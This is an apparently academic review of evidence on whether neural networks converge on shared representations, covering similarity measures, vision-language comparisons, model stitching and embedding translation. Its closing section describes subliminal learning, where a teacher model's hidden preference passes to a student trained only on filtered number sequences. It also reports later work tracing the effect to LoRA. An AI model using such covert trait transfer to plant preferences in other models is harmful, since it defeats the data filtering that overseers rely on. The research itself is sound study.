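Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and varied the proportion of training examples the two had in common. CKA generally rose with the overlap in both image classifiers and small language models.

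Li and colleagues also varied the task while keeping the images the same. Each image contained a coloured shape and a digit. In one condition, one network had to name the shape and the other the digit. In another, both had to name the shape, digit and colour, and CKA between them was higher. This supports the idea that a shared task makes networks alike, but the task also became harder, with the number of categories rising from eight or ten to 800, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The networks were also small, and the study did not vary capability separately.

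Shared architecture seems to affect how similar models are in overall geometry more than how similar they are in neighbourhoods. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three models that read only from left to right had higher CKA with one another than with part of FLAN-T5, which reads in both directions. A nearest-neighbour score did not separate the two groups. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the comparison of transformers with state-space models. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' shared preferences and available hardware push developers towards similar designs.

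A better test of architecture would train different designs on the same text. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes 18 models trained this way, with a transformer, a state-space model and a modern recurrent network for each of six seeds. All three architectures received the same sequences at the same steps. The study analyses behaviour rather than internals, and training lasted only 4,000 steps.

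Distillation is the least studied of the three explanations. Li and colleagues mention it as a deliberate way to make models similar but do not test it. It is unlikely to explain the results for Pythia, because the Pile dates from before chatbot-generated text became common on the web. It could well affect comparisons of newer models.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt to remove shared text. It uses sentences and their translations to compare models that each learned a single language from a separate collection of text. Across 36 language pairs, the average CKA in the last layer was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when the translations were shuffled so that they no longer matched. Similarity also persisted between larger models from different research groups.

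CKA rose steadily as the training text for each language grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. The models trained on 100 and 1,000 megabytes had the same architecture, so differences in design or width can't explain the rise between them. Models that predicted text better were also more alike across languages, although grammatical similarity between the languages was a stronger predictor than model quality.

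Even this study doesn't fully separate capability from shared data, because text in two languages can describe the same events and some web pages are translations of others. A larger collection improves the model, but it is also likely to share more topics with the other language's collection. None of these studies varies capability while holding fixed the overlap in content, the architecture and the use of other models' outputs.

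## Comparisons between models of images and models of text

A network trained only on photographs and a network trained only on text have no training examples in common. If they still put the same things near each other, shared training data can't explain it, though it often can for two language models. Comparing them is therefore the most direct test of the Platonic representation hypothesis. Researchers have argued about the result since 2024, mostly using the same few dozen models and the same 1,024 pictures.

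### Shared neighbours among captioned pictures

A language model can't take a photograph as input, so Huh and colleagues used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave each picture to a vision model and its caption to a language model, and computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 10. For example, a photograph of a lighthouse might have photographs of a pier and a cliff among its ten nearest neighbours. These count towards the score if their captions are also among the ten nearest neighbours of the lighthouse's caption.

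The language models came from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA), and the vision models were transformers trained by several methods. The number of neighbours a language model shared with the vision models rose almost linearly with how well it predicted web text. Better vision models also shared more neighbours with the language models. Agreement was higher for CLIP, a vision model trained on pictures with their captions, but it dropped after CLIP was trained further to sort photographs into categories, so getting better at one narrow task may make a network less like the others.

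In a smaller test, Huh and colleagues counted how often colours occur close together in photographs, then arranged the colours so that those often found together were near each other. This arrangement resembled both the arrangement of colour words in two language models and a standard map of how people perceive colour differences.

The level of agreement was much less impressive than the trend. Scores reached only 0.16 out of 1, against about 0.01 for unrelated models, so the models shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

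### Similarity that comes from size alone

Larger language models are usually more capable, but Gröger and colleagues showed that they can also get higher similarity scores without having anything in common with the vision model. The width and number of layers both contribute to this bias.

The CKA expected by chance is of order d/n, where d is the width of the layers and n is the number of inputs. If two layers' units respond to the inputs independently of each other, the correlation between a unit in one layer and a unit in the other would be zero with infinitely many inputs. With n inputs, the square of that correlation averages about 1/(n − 1). CKA's numerator adds up these squares over every pair of units, so the errors accumulate instead of cancelling. In the comparisons between images and text, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8.

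Shi and colleagues give an exact formula. If we pair the pictures and captions at random, the average CKA is

$$\frac{\sqrt{D_A D_B}}{n-1}$$

where D_A and D_B are the effective dimensions of the two layers, roughly the number of directions in which their activations vary appreciably. With 1,024 inputs, two layers with an effective dimension of 100 score about 0.10 by chance, and two layers with an effective dimension of 400 score about 0.39. The neighbour score doesn't have this problem, because its chance level of k/(n − 1) is the same at every width.

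Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model corresponds to which layer of a vision model, so Huh and colleagues compared every pair of layers and reported the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs to compare, and the highest of many chance scores tends to rise with the number of comparisons. If the chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of 100 would on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Scores from neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but it still favours deeper models.

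Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures. They then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they take a threshold c that only about 5 percent of the shuffled results exceed, and rescale the real score s:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right)$$

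For example, a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 drops to 0.20, while a neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 drops only to about 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the original Wikipedia pictures. The correlation between CKA and the language models' capability ranking fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no agreement after the correction. The models' representations therefore matched in which pictures were neighbours but not in how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues found a similar pattern with video models and proposed a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that capable networks converge on shared neighbourhoods rather than on a shared overall geometry.

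### Neighbours in a larger collection

A picture's nearest neighbour in a collection of 1,024 is often not very similar to it. If the collection has only one other picture of a car, two different models may both choose it as a car's nearest neighbour because there is nothing better. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the agreement would survive if the models had closer matches to choose from. It kept the original 1,024 pictures as starting points but searched for their neighbours in collections of up to 15 million.

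In a large collection, a vision model might place a car closest to another car photographed from the same angle, while a language model might place its caption closest to one that names the same make. Both matches are reasonable, but they are different pictures. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score at k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew. The nearest neighbour was the same in both models for 5.8 percent of the pictures in the small collection and 0.1 percent in the largest. Koepke and colleagues saw a similar decline when they compared text with video and with sound.

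A larger collection makes every comparison stricter, but that doesn't explain the whole drop, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections. The score of 0.008 is far above chance, which is less than one in a million in a collection of that size, but two models with the same representation would have the same nearest neighbours however large the collection was.

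The score stayed stable as the collection grew if k was always 1 percent of the collection's size. In a collection of 15 million, this means comparing lists of 150,000 neighbours. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 percent, so the original test had measured agreement about broad categories. If Koepke and colleagues are right about this, the neighbourhoods that survived the shuffling correction weren't very local.

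The trend with capability also depended on the number of neighbours compared. Among one million pictures, better language models no longer shared more of the ten nearest neighbours with DINOv2, but did share more of the nearest 1 percent.

The neighbour score fell again when Koepke and colleagues stopped pairing each picture with exactly one caption and added several generated captions per picture, or several generated pictures per caption. They consider this a flaw in the score, because when several pictures share a caption, a picture's nearest neighbour may be another picture with that caption, while the caption's nearest neighbour must be the caption of something else.

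### Newer language models and better captions

If greater capability brings language models closer to vision models, the trend should continue in models released after the original study. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the pictures that study used. They fitted a line to the older models and used it to predict the scores of newer ones. The newer models were those that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest model in the original study, on at least one benchmark.

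The result depended on the measure of capability. For tests of science, general knowledge, arithmetic and logic, the old line predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than their average did (R² between −1.75 and −0.58). The newer models were more capable, but their agreement had levelled off. Leaving out models with extra training as assistants or reasoners made no difference. For predicting Wikipedia text and choosing sensible endings to everyday situations, the old line still had some predictive value, with R² of 0.49 and 0.30 respectively.

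The Wikipedia captions could explain some of this plateau, since they are short and uneven in quality. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, on several collections. The correlation between a language model's agreement with DINOv3 and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.46 on the Wikipedia pictures and 0.66 on DOCCI, a collection with long, careful descriptions written by people. The shuffling correction did not change the DOCCI figure.

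Length wasn't the main reason, because the correlation was still 0.59 after a language model cut the DOCCI descriptions to a tenth of their length. Agreement on DOCCI also rose with accuracy on science questions, but had no significant correlation with accuracy on arithmetic problems. The trend may therefore reflect knowledge about things that appear in pictures rather than general capability. Herbst and colleagues used about a thousand pictures and ten neighbours, so their result concerns broad categories too. It is good evidence that newer models continue the trend at that level, but doesn't resolve the objection about close neighbours.

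A much less capable text model can also agree more with an image model. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, trained a text model with 109 million weights to give matching representations to two descriptions of the same scene. On the original Wikipedia pictures, its agreement score with DINOv2 was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model 660 times larger. The small model only turns text into vectors, so it is far less capable than Qwen by ordinary standards.

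The small model's training texts all came with images on the web, which probably helped. But a model trained to predict the next word on the same texts reached only 0.111. The difference seems to come from the objective, which is part of the task. This supports the idea that the task shapes a network's internals but counts against capability as the main cause. Balestriero and LeCun also prove that, in an idealized world, image and text networks trained separately in this way learn the same representation up to a rotation. The proof requires that the training pairs link the same events in both media and that each observation identifies its event, but a real caption seldom identifies its event.

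### How close two media can come

A score of 0.16 or 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing how other pairs of models score. Herbst and colleagues found that some separately trained vision and text models scored above 0.3 on pictures with good captions. This was higher than the score between the image and text halves of CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. With good captions, agreement between vision and text models is therefore substantial, but still well below the score of about 0.5 for two vision models or two language models.

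Huh and colleagues had expected the information missing from captions to limit agreement, and they found that agreement increased with longer captions. Koepke and colleagues tested whether enough description would eliminate the remaining disagreement. They had the model Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs, and compared DINOv2 with 12 language models that read the captions. Agreement rose with caption length but stopped rising somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

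The agreement between good vision models served as a ceiling for judging the agreement that remained between vision and language models. The latter was 83–92 percent of the ceiling in CKA but only 51–58 percent in RSA. The two figures differ because CKA gives most weight to the few directions in which the models' representations of the pictures vary most, while RSA compares the order of all the distances between those representations. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three main directions in each model, the RSA between vision and language was 0.75. Restoring the other directions lowered it to 0.55 but did not lower the agreement between pairs of vision models, so those directions are not just noise.

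Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share a coarse layout but organize the details differently. One of their results suggests that this is too simple. When they compared distances only among pictures of the same category, such as one breed of dog, agreement was 77–85 percent of the ceiling, compared with 51–58 percent for all pictures together. If the models differed mainly in fine detail, one would expect them to agree least within a category.

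Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that the mismatch will persist at any scale because pictures and captions contain different information. In one of their examples, two photographs both have captions about a small bird on a branch. The captions have a similarity of 0.97, where 1 is the maximum, but the photographs have a similarity of −0.06. Across a large collection, the typical gap between image similarity and text similarity was about three times the gap between the similarities from two models of the same medium.

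That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because the same-medium models were two sizes of one design. When Gideoni and colleagues compared DINOv3 with CLIP's image encoder, the gap was about three times larger still, although both models take only images. The measure therefore responds to differences in training at least as much as to differences in medium. Their other test used analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Text models put the right answer among the ten nearest concepts more than 75 percent of the time, and vision models less than 45 percent. A linear map that matched every concept would preserve such analogies, so this difference is better evidence that no such map exists. Some of the concepts, such as countries, are hard to show in a photograph, which supports the argument because it is one way the two media differ.

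### Spanning trees

After the shuffling correction, models still shared neighbours but their CKA scores fell, which suggested that they agree locally but not globally. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that the two scores differ in more than whether they measure local or global agreement. The neighbour score depends only on which pictures are close, while CKA also depends on how close they are. The team therefore wanted a global score that ignores exact distances.

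The score uses minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree links all the pictures without loops, using the least total length. In the earlier example, one network places five pictures along a line, with the cat at 0, the dog at 1, the horse at 3, the car at 10 and the truck at 12. Its tree links cat to dog, dog to horse, horse to car, and car to truck. If another network swaps the dog and the horse, its tree links cat to horse, horse to dog, dog to car, and car to truck. The trees share two of their four links, so the score is 0.5.

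You et al. computed this score for 204 pairs of vision and language models, with the shuffling correction. All the pairs agreed more than expected by chance, and larger models generally agreed more. They concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

Next, they put the lengths of the links in both models on a common scale and gave less credit for a shared link if its length differed between the two. The table gives the results for three levels of strictness. Its first column shows how much credit remains for a link that is 10 percent longer in one model than in the other.

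| Credit for a 10 percent mismatch | Neighbour score that remains | Tree score that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 39% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| Less than 0.01% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Neighbour and tree scores fell at almost the same rate, and the trend with capability flattened in both. You and colleagues infer that the important distinction is between which pictures are linked and how far apart they are, rather than between local and global structure. The table suggests that a shared link typically differs in length by about 10 percent. That is large compared with the difference in distance between a picture's tenth and eleventh nearest neighbours, which is often only a few percent.

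The tree score and the neighbour score partly measure the same thing because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a minimum spanning tree always links each picture to its nearest neighbour. In the tree for the first network above, three of the four links join a picture to its nearest neighbour, and only the link from horse to car joins one group to another. Among the vision and language models that Shi and colleagues studied, about 88 percent of the links that both trees shared were nearest-neighbour links. This helps explain the correlation of 0.968 that You and colleagues found between the two scores.

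Nearest-neighbour links make up about 85 percent of each tree, so the figure of 88 percent doesn't mean that the longer links disagree. The links between groups also matched more often than chance in at least 93 percent of the pairs, which means some global structure is shared. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that this part of the agreement increases with model size, which convergence requires.

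### A correction that can reverse a trend

Shi and colleagues argue that the dispute arises partly because the studies use tests of different strength. Two models that agree on every distance must also agree on the order of the distances, on every picture's neighbours and on the spanning tree, but the reverse does not hold. The idealized learners in Huh and colleagues' theory agree on every distance, but the evidence from real models comes from comparing lists of neighbours, which is one of the weakest tests available.

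They also found a problem with applying the shuffling correction to the best pair of layers. The threshold lies near the highest chance level of any layer pair, even if the best real score comes from a different pair. Suppose a small language model has a best CKA of 0.50 with some vision model, and a large one has 0.55. If the highest chance levels are 0.20 and 0.40, the corrected scores are about 0.38 and 0.25. The larger model now seems less similar to the vision model, perhaps only because one of its other layers has a high effective dimension.

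The next table shows how this affected four families of language models. The figures are rank correlations between a model's size and its best CKA, averaged over vision models, so 1 means CKA always rises with size.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where CKA rose faster than the threshold. But when Shi and colleagues applied the correction to a fixed middle or final layer, the trend kept its direction in all four families. The loss of the trend in CKA is therefore weak evidence against convergence in overall geometry.

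It isn't evidence that overall geometry is converging, either. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families have only three sizes each, too few for a reliable trend. Shi and colleagues had predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would survive if they corrected each pair of layers before choosing the best pair, but it reversed.

Cutting off the most extreme activations, an earlier step in the analysis, can matter just as much. Most of these studies do this before measuring distances, as Huh and colleagues did. This is reasonable because a few units in a transformer can have activations so large that they dominate the distances. For BLOOMZ at the middle layer, the trends were 0.70 in CKA and 0.84 in shared neighbours with this step, but −1.00 and −0.92 without it. So even the trend in shared neighbours, which remained after the shuffling correction, can depend on whether extreme activations are cut off.

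Shi and colleagues accept that agreement falls in larger collections, but they say at least part of the fall comes from a change in what the score measures. If the score always uses the ten nearest neighbours, those neighbours get closer as the collection grows, so the score compares the models at shorter distances. They tested this on collections of 256 to 16,384 pictures. Each doubling cut agreement by about a third between vision and language models, about 14 percent between vision models, and less than 1 percent between language models that differed only in their random seed.

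I think this is mainly a clarification. What the score measures does change as the collection grows, but agreement falls much faster between vision and language models than between other pairs, so they do differ more at short distances.

Shi and colleagues also ruled out one simple explanation of the difference, that pretrained vision and language models differ only in how they stretch the scale of distances, as contrastive learners with different objectives can. If that were so, a suitable stretching function would make their distances match. But beyond a simple change of scale and offset, the best such function typically explained only about 0.1 percent of the mismatch or less. The models differ in which distances are longer, as well as in how much longer they are.

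### What remains in dispute

The broad groupings in vision and language models match far more than expected by chance, but much less than those in two models for the same medium. The studies' results are all consistent with this. Researchers also agree that it is easier to find items that are neighbours in both models than distances that match across them. They disagree about whether greater capability closes the gap between vision and language models.

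Greater capability probably makes the broad groupings in image and text models more alike, if the captions are good and capability means knowledge of the world rather than skill at arithmetic. Whether it makes their overall geometry more alike depends on the choice of layers and the correction used. The only large test of close neighbours found no trend, but it used short Wikipedia captions and kept the vision model fixed. An experiment that improved both the vision models and the language models, and compared them on millions of pictures with detailed captions, could settle much of this. So far, these comparisons support convergence only at a coarse level.

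### From similar geometry to a model of reality

Even perfect agreement between models would not prove the Platonic hypothesis's claim that their shared structure is a model of reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply to neural networks a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a network enters a certain state whenever it receives a picture of a dog, and sometimes when it receives a badly lit picture of a horse. The state might represent dogs, with occasional errors, or it might represent "dog or badly lit horse", with no errors. The correlation between pictures and states fits both descriptions. A second network with the same geometry doesn't help, because the same ambiguity applies to it.

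Landau and Keren favour the view that what a state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it. On this view, experiments that alter a network's activations are more relevant than similarity scores. For example, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) took a direction from a text-only language model, rotated it into the visual part of another model, and changed that model's answer about a photograph from "dog" to "elephant".

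Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that models for different media share a structure but doubt that it shows us fundamental reality. People took the photographs and wrote the text, using human senses under the conditions found on Earth, so the shared structure might reflect what people notice and choose to record. This is compatible with the modest form of Huh and colleagues' claim, that networks converge on a statistical model of whatever produces their data, since human habits help produce the data. But it undermines the inference that if networks agree, they have found a structure that exists independently of human observers.

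## Tests that swap or translate parts between models

Similarity scores don't measure how either network uses its activations, which matters if Landau and Keren are right about representation. In a swap test, researchers feed one network's activations into another and check whether the second network can use them. Suppose a language model marks negation by shifting its activations slightly in one direction. Removing that shift would hardly change a score based on all the distances between sentences, but a model that received the activations without it could not distinguish "the door is locked" from "the door is not locked".

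Swaps have a weakness of their own, because the connector that converts between the two networks' coordinates may do some of the work.

### From early layers to whole networks

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching for image networks in 2015. According to Koepke and colleagues, they found that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that good networks with the same architecture could be stitched together with little loss in performance, even if one had learned from labelled photographs and the other from unlabelled ones. They also found that early layers from a network with more units, more training data or longer training could improve a weaker network.

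This was some of the best early evidence for the convergence reading. If better networks had developed unrelated representations, a weaker network's late layers should have gained nothing from them. This inference depends on the assumption that networks with very different internals could not be stitched together, which later experiments undermined.

### Networks that use different cues

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained networks to solve the same problem in different ways. Each handwritten digit in their pictures had its own background colour, so a network could name the digit from its shape or its colour. One network was trained on pictures with random colours, so it had to use shape. Another learned to name the colour behind randomly chosen digits.

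Both networks did well on pictures where the background colour matched the digit. Smith and colleagues stitched the early layers of the colour network into the shape network, and on those pictures the stitched network was more accurate than the shape network alone. The two networks were compatible by the usual standard, even though they would classify a digit on the wrong background differently.

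The colour network's early layers might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues took a network trained on plain patches of colour and stitched it into one trained on grey digits, using only colour patches to train and test the connector. The combined network was 100 percent accurate at every layer they tried, although none of its inputs contained a digit.

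They then did without the first network. They chose ten random vectors, one for each class, and made 6,000 noisy copies of each. The digit network classified these copies with full accuracy when a connector fed them in. They also tried similar noise in a network trained on ImageNet photographs. This failed at the first two positions tested, but at the other four the network classified the noise with at least 96 percent accuracy, compared with 76 percent on real photographs.

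Some algebra explains why this is so easy. If ten cluster centres c₁ to c₁₀ are linearly independent, then for any ten target points t₁ to t₁₀ there is a matrix W with

$$Wc_i=t_i\quad\text{for every } i$$

A linear connector can therefore send each cluster to a point that the receiving network already assigns to the desired class, whatever the clusters originally stood for. This works as long as the clusters are well separated. When Smith and colleagues added more noise, so that the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell.

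In the noise experiments, unlike in ordinary stitching, the connector learned a task that the receiving network had never seen. The experiment with matching colours and digits is stronger evidence against Bansal and colleagues' inference because it followed their procedure, though it involved only ten categories and a deliberately planted shortcut. Experiments could test whether large networks trained on varied data often rely on such different cues, but stitching accuracy alone would not reveal it.

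A failed stitch can also have several explanations. Smith and colleagues could not stitch a network trained on artificially textured pictures into an ordinary ImageNet network without a large loss. There may have been no suitable linear map, training may not have found it, or the first network may have been worse at separating its categories.

Researchers have proposed several ways to prevent a connector from succeeding without matching the receiving network's usual activations. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) distinguishes training the connector to give correct final answers from training it to reproduce the activations the receiving network would have had for the same input. The second is stricter because a connector can give correct answers without reproducing those activations. In the noise experiment, for example, it could do so by sending every member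 of a class to nearly the same point, whereas real pictures of a digit produce varied activations. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) likewise points out that a connector can succeed without reproducing the natural variation in the receiving network.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from an untrained network as a control, as Bansal and colleagues did. This control detects a connector powerful enough to solve the task alone. It would not detect the problem that Smith and colleagues found, because only a trained network sorts its inputs into neat clusters, whichever cue it uses.

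*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that the failure occurs because ordinary stitching doesn't account for what each network ignores, such as shape in a network that relies on colour. Its method tests compatibility backwards as well as forwards. This was much better at telling apart networks that relied on different cues, and it found incompatibilities that the standard test had missed. Successful stitches that predate these stricter tests are therefore weak evidence that two networks encode the same information.

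### Planners made from two models

Stitching is more demanding when the combined network has to do more than choose a category. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. Each network had a fixed image encoder, which turned the scene into vectors, and a trainable six-layer predictor. During planning, a search program proposed sequences of actions, and the predictor predicted their results by repeatedly taking its own output as input, so small errors could build up.

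Li, Ma and colleagues joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another and measured how often the combination reached its goal in two simulated environments. The predictors had the same design but received features from different encoders (DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE).

| First three layers | Last three layers | Success in PointMaze | Success in Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
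| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

On their own, the DINOv2 and SigLIP planners succeeded every time in PointMaze and 86 to 90 percent of the time in Wall. Joining them reduced their success rate slightly in one direction in PointMaze and by about a quarter in Wall.

Li, Ma and colleagues attribute the last two failures to MAE, which was the weakest of the three planners in Wall. That doesn't fully explain them, because the MAE planner succeeded more than half the time on its own. Its first three layers must therefore have carried enough information for its last three to use, yet the other predictors' late layers could not use that information, even with a connector in between. The connectors were small nonlinear networks, more flexible than the linear maps in most stitching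 studies, so the failures are stronger evidence that the models differ and the successes are weaker evidence that they are alike.

The two strongest planners were the most compatible pair in Wall, as the convergence reading predicts, but three encoders are too few to establish a trend. Training also made the SigLIP and MAE predictors' neighbourhoods more similar to those of a DINOv2 predictor over the first ten passes through the data. After that, the similarity did not rise steadily, and it was partly independent of how well the predictors planned. A predictor that used features from ResNet, an older design, remained dissimilar throughout.

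### Translation without paired examples

Stitching connectors learn from matched inputs and often from correct answers, so training can fit them to the task. A connector that learns from neither has to rely on structure the two networks already share.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built such a connector for text-embedding models. Their method, vec2vec, receives two collections of vectors, produced by different models from different texts, with no indication of which vectors correspond. It converts both collections into a shared space and out again, and training imposes four demands:

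- Translated vectors should be indistinguishable from the target model's real ones, according to a second network that tries to tell them apart.
- A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should come back unchanged.
- So should a vector translated to the other model and back.
- Translation should preserve the similarities between pairs of texts.

Jha and colleagues trained a translator on a million texts from each model, then used it to translate the vectors for 8,192 new texts. They checked whether each translated vector was closest to the target model's vector for the same text. Across 20 combinations of five models, this was true 82 to 100 percent of the time. Guessing would succeed about once in 8,000 tries.

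Part of this success came from three of the models sharing the same underlying network, BERT. Their vectors matched at least 99 percent of the time without any translation, probably because they had kept much of BERT's coordinate system through later training. The cases with different underlying networks are more informative. Untranslated vectors matched no better than chance in those cases, but vec2vec was still right at least 82 percent of the time.

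The translations were less reliable on unfamiliar material. Jha and colleagues had trained them on questions and Wikipedia passages. On medical records, accuracy between models with different underlying networks ranged from 1 to 60 percent. Translation into and out of CLIP, which had learned from both images and text, ranged from almost complete failure to 72 percent accuracy. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and reported the best run.

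*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) showed that most of this machinery was unnecessary. Its simpler method groups each model's vectors into about 20 clusters and matches the clusters by their similarities to one another, without any information about what they represent. Suppose one model has clusters 1, 2 and 3, with similarities of 0.8 between 1 and 2, 0.3 between 2 and 3, and 0.1 between 1 and 3. Another has clusters A, B and C, with similarities of 0.8 between A and C, 0.3 between A and B, and 0.1 between B and C. The only matching that preserves all three similarities pairs 1 with C, 2 with A and 3 with B.

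Dar uses the matched clusters to form rough pairs of vectors, then computes the rotation that best maps one set onto the other. Applying the rotation gives better pairs, which give a better rotation, and the process repeats. On the same 20 combinations, this method found the right text 96 to 100 percent of the time. It used 60,000 texts and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor.

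A rotation preserves every distance, so this is better evidence of shared geometry than a successful stitch. The geometries still differed. After the average vector was removed, the cosine similarity between a translated vector and its target was only about 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match. That was enough to identify the right text because the other 8,191 texts had vectors further from the translated one. The five models were fairly small, with 109 to 278 million parameters, and the studies did not test whether vectors from more capable models are easier to translate.

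Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, extended the approach to images and text. They improved the matching of clusters and tested 21 combinations of a vision model and a language model on everyday photographs and captions. For each translated item, they calculated the fraction of candidates that were closer to it than its true partner was. This fraction would be 0.5 by chance and 0 for a perfect translation. The average was 0.154, so about 154 of 1,000 captions would be closer to a photograph than its own caption. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, scored 0.0006.

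The translation was therefore accurate enough to identify the general subject but not the particular caption. When the photographs and captions came from different collections, so that the training data contained no hidden true pairs, the average rose only to 0.236. Koepke and colleagues had objected that earlier successes came from restricted settings, such as small sets of categories. The new result answers much of that objection and is consistent with their finding that the two kinds of model share a coarse layout but not fine detail.

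Schnaus and colleagues also reran the text-only comparison, averaging over all runs instead of choosing the best. By the same measure, vec2vec scored 0.41, not far from chance, while Dar's method scored 0.0003. The shared geometry of text models thus seems robust, although vec2vec, the first method for exploiting it, was unreliable.

In a wider set of tests, from chemistry to astronomy, the CKA between two models accounted for 69 percent of the variation in how well translation worked. This supports CKA as a measure, since it links the score to how well a connector performs. But computing CKA requires matched examples, so researchers without them cannot yet predict whether a translation will succeed.

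### Carrying over a single direction

A map between two models' activations should also translate steering directions, which are vectors that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If the map is y = Wx + b, where x is the first model's activations and y is the second's, then adding v to x adds Wv to y. So if adding v makes the first model more polite, adding Wv should do the same in the second.

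A map between two models might translate nearly every text correctly and still get the one relevant direction wrong, particularly if that direction accounts for little of the variation between texts. Researchers therefore have to add the translated direction to the second model and see how its behavior changes. In one successful test by Murphy and Brostow, the answer changed from "dog" to "elephant". A single changed answer shows that a direction can carry over, but not how often this works or whether it works better between more capable models. Finding out would require translating many directions between weak models and between strong ones, with random directions of the same length as a control.

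### Traits that pass through unrelated data

One striking piece of evidence that models keep individual internals comes from training one model on another's outputs. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. The preference passed to students that had the same starting weights as the teacher, but mostly not to others.

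A short calculation suggests why the starting weights could matter. Suppose the student has weights θ, and the teacher is a slightly altered copy with weights θ + Δ. For any input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs change with the weights. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, we take the dot product with Δ:

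$$\Delta\cdot\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The result is never negative, whatever the input is about, so training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers can also move it towards the teacher's other habits. The calculation doesn't apply to a student with unrelated weights, because Δ is then large and J differs between the two models. It also doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer. Finally, it assumes that the teacher's weights were altered, but the animal-loving teacher only had an extra instruction in its prompt.

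Later work found the effect fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied students trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a compact correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complicated it can be. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, the untrained student mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 1 percent at rank 2, 50 percent at rank 32 and 10 percent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when training could change all the weights.

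It also depended on the surrounding text. The student had trained with a standard opening instruction that identified it as Qwen. Without that instruction, the figure at rank 32 fell from 50 to 13 percent. Nief and colleagues found that most of the effect came from the correction acting on the word "Qwen" in the model's early layers. When they copied activations from those layers into an uncorrected copy of the model, the preference appeared there too. This swap needed no connector because the two copies shared the same coordinates.

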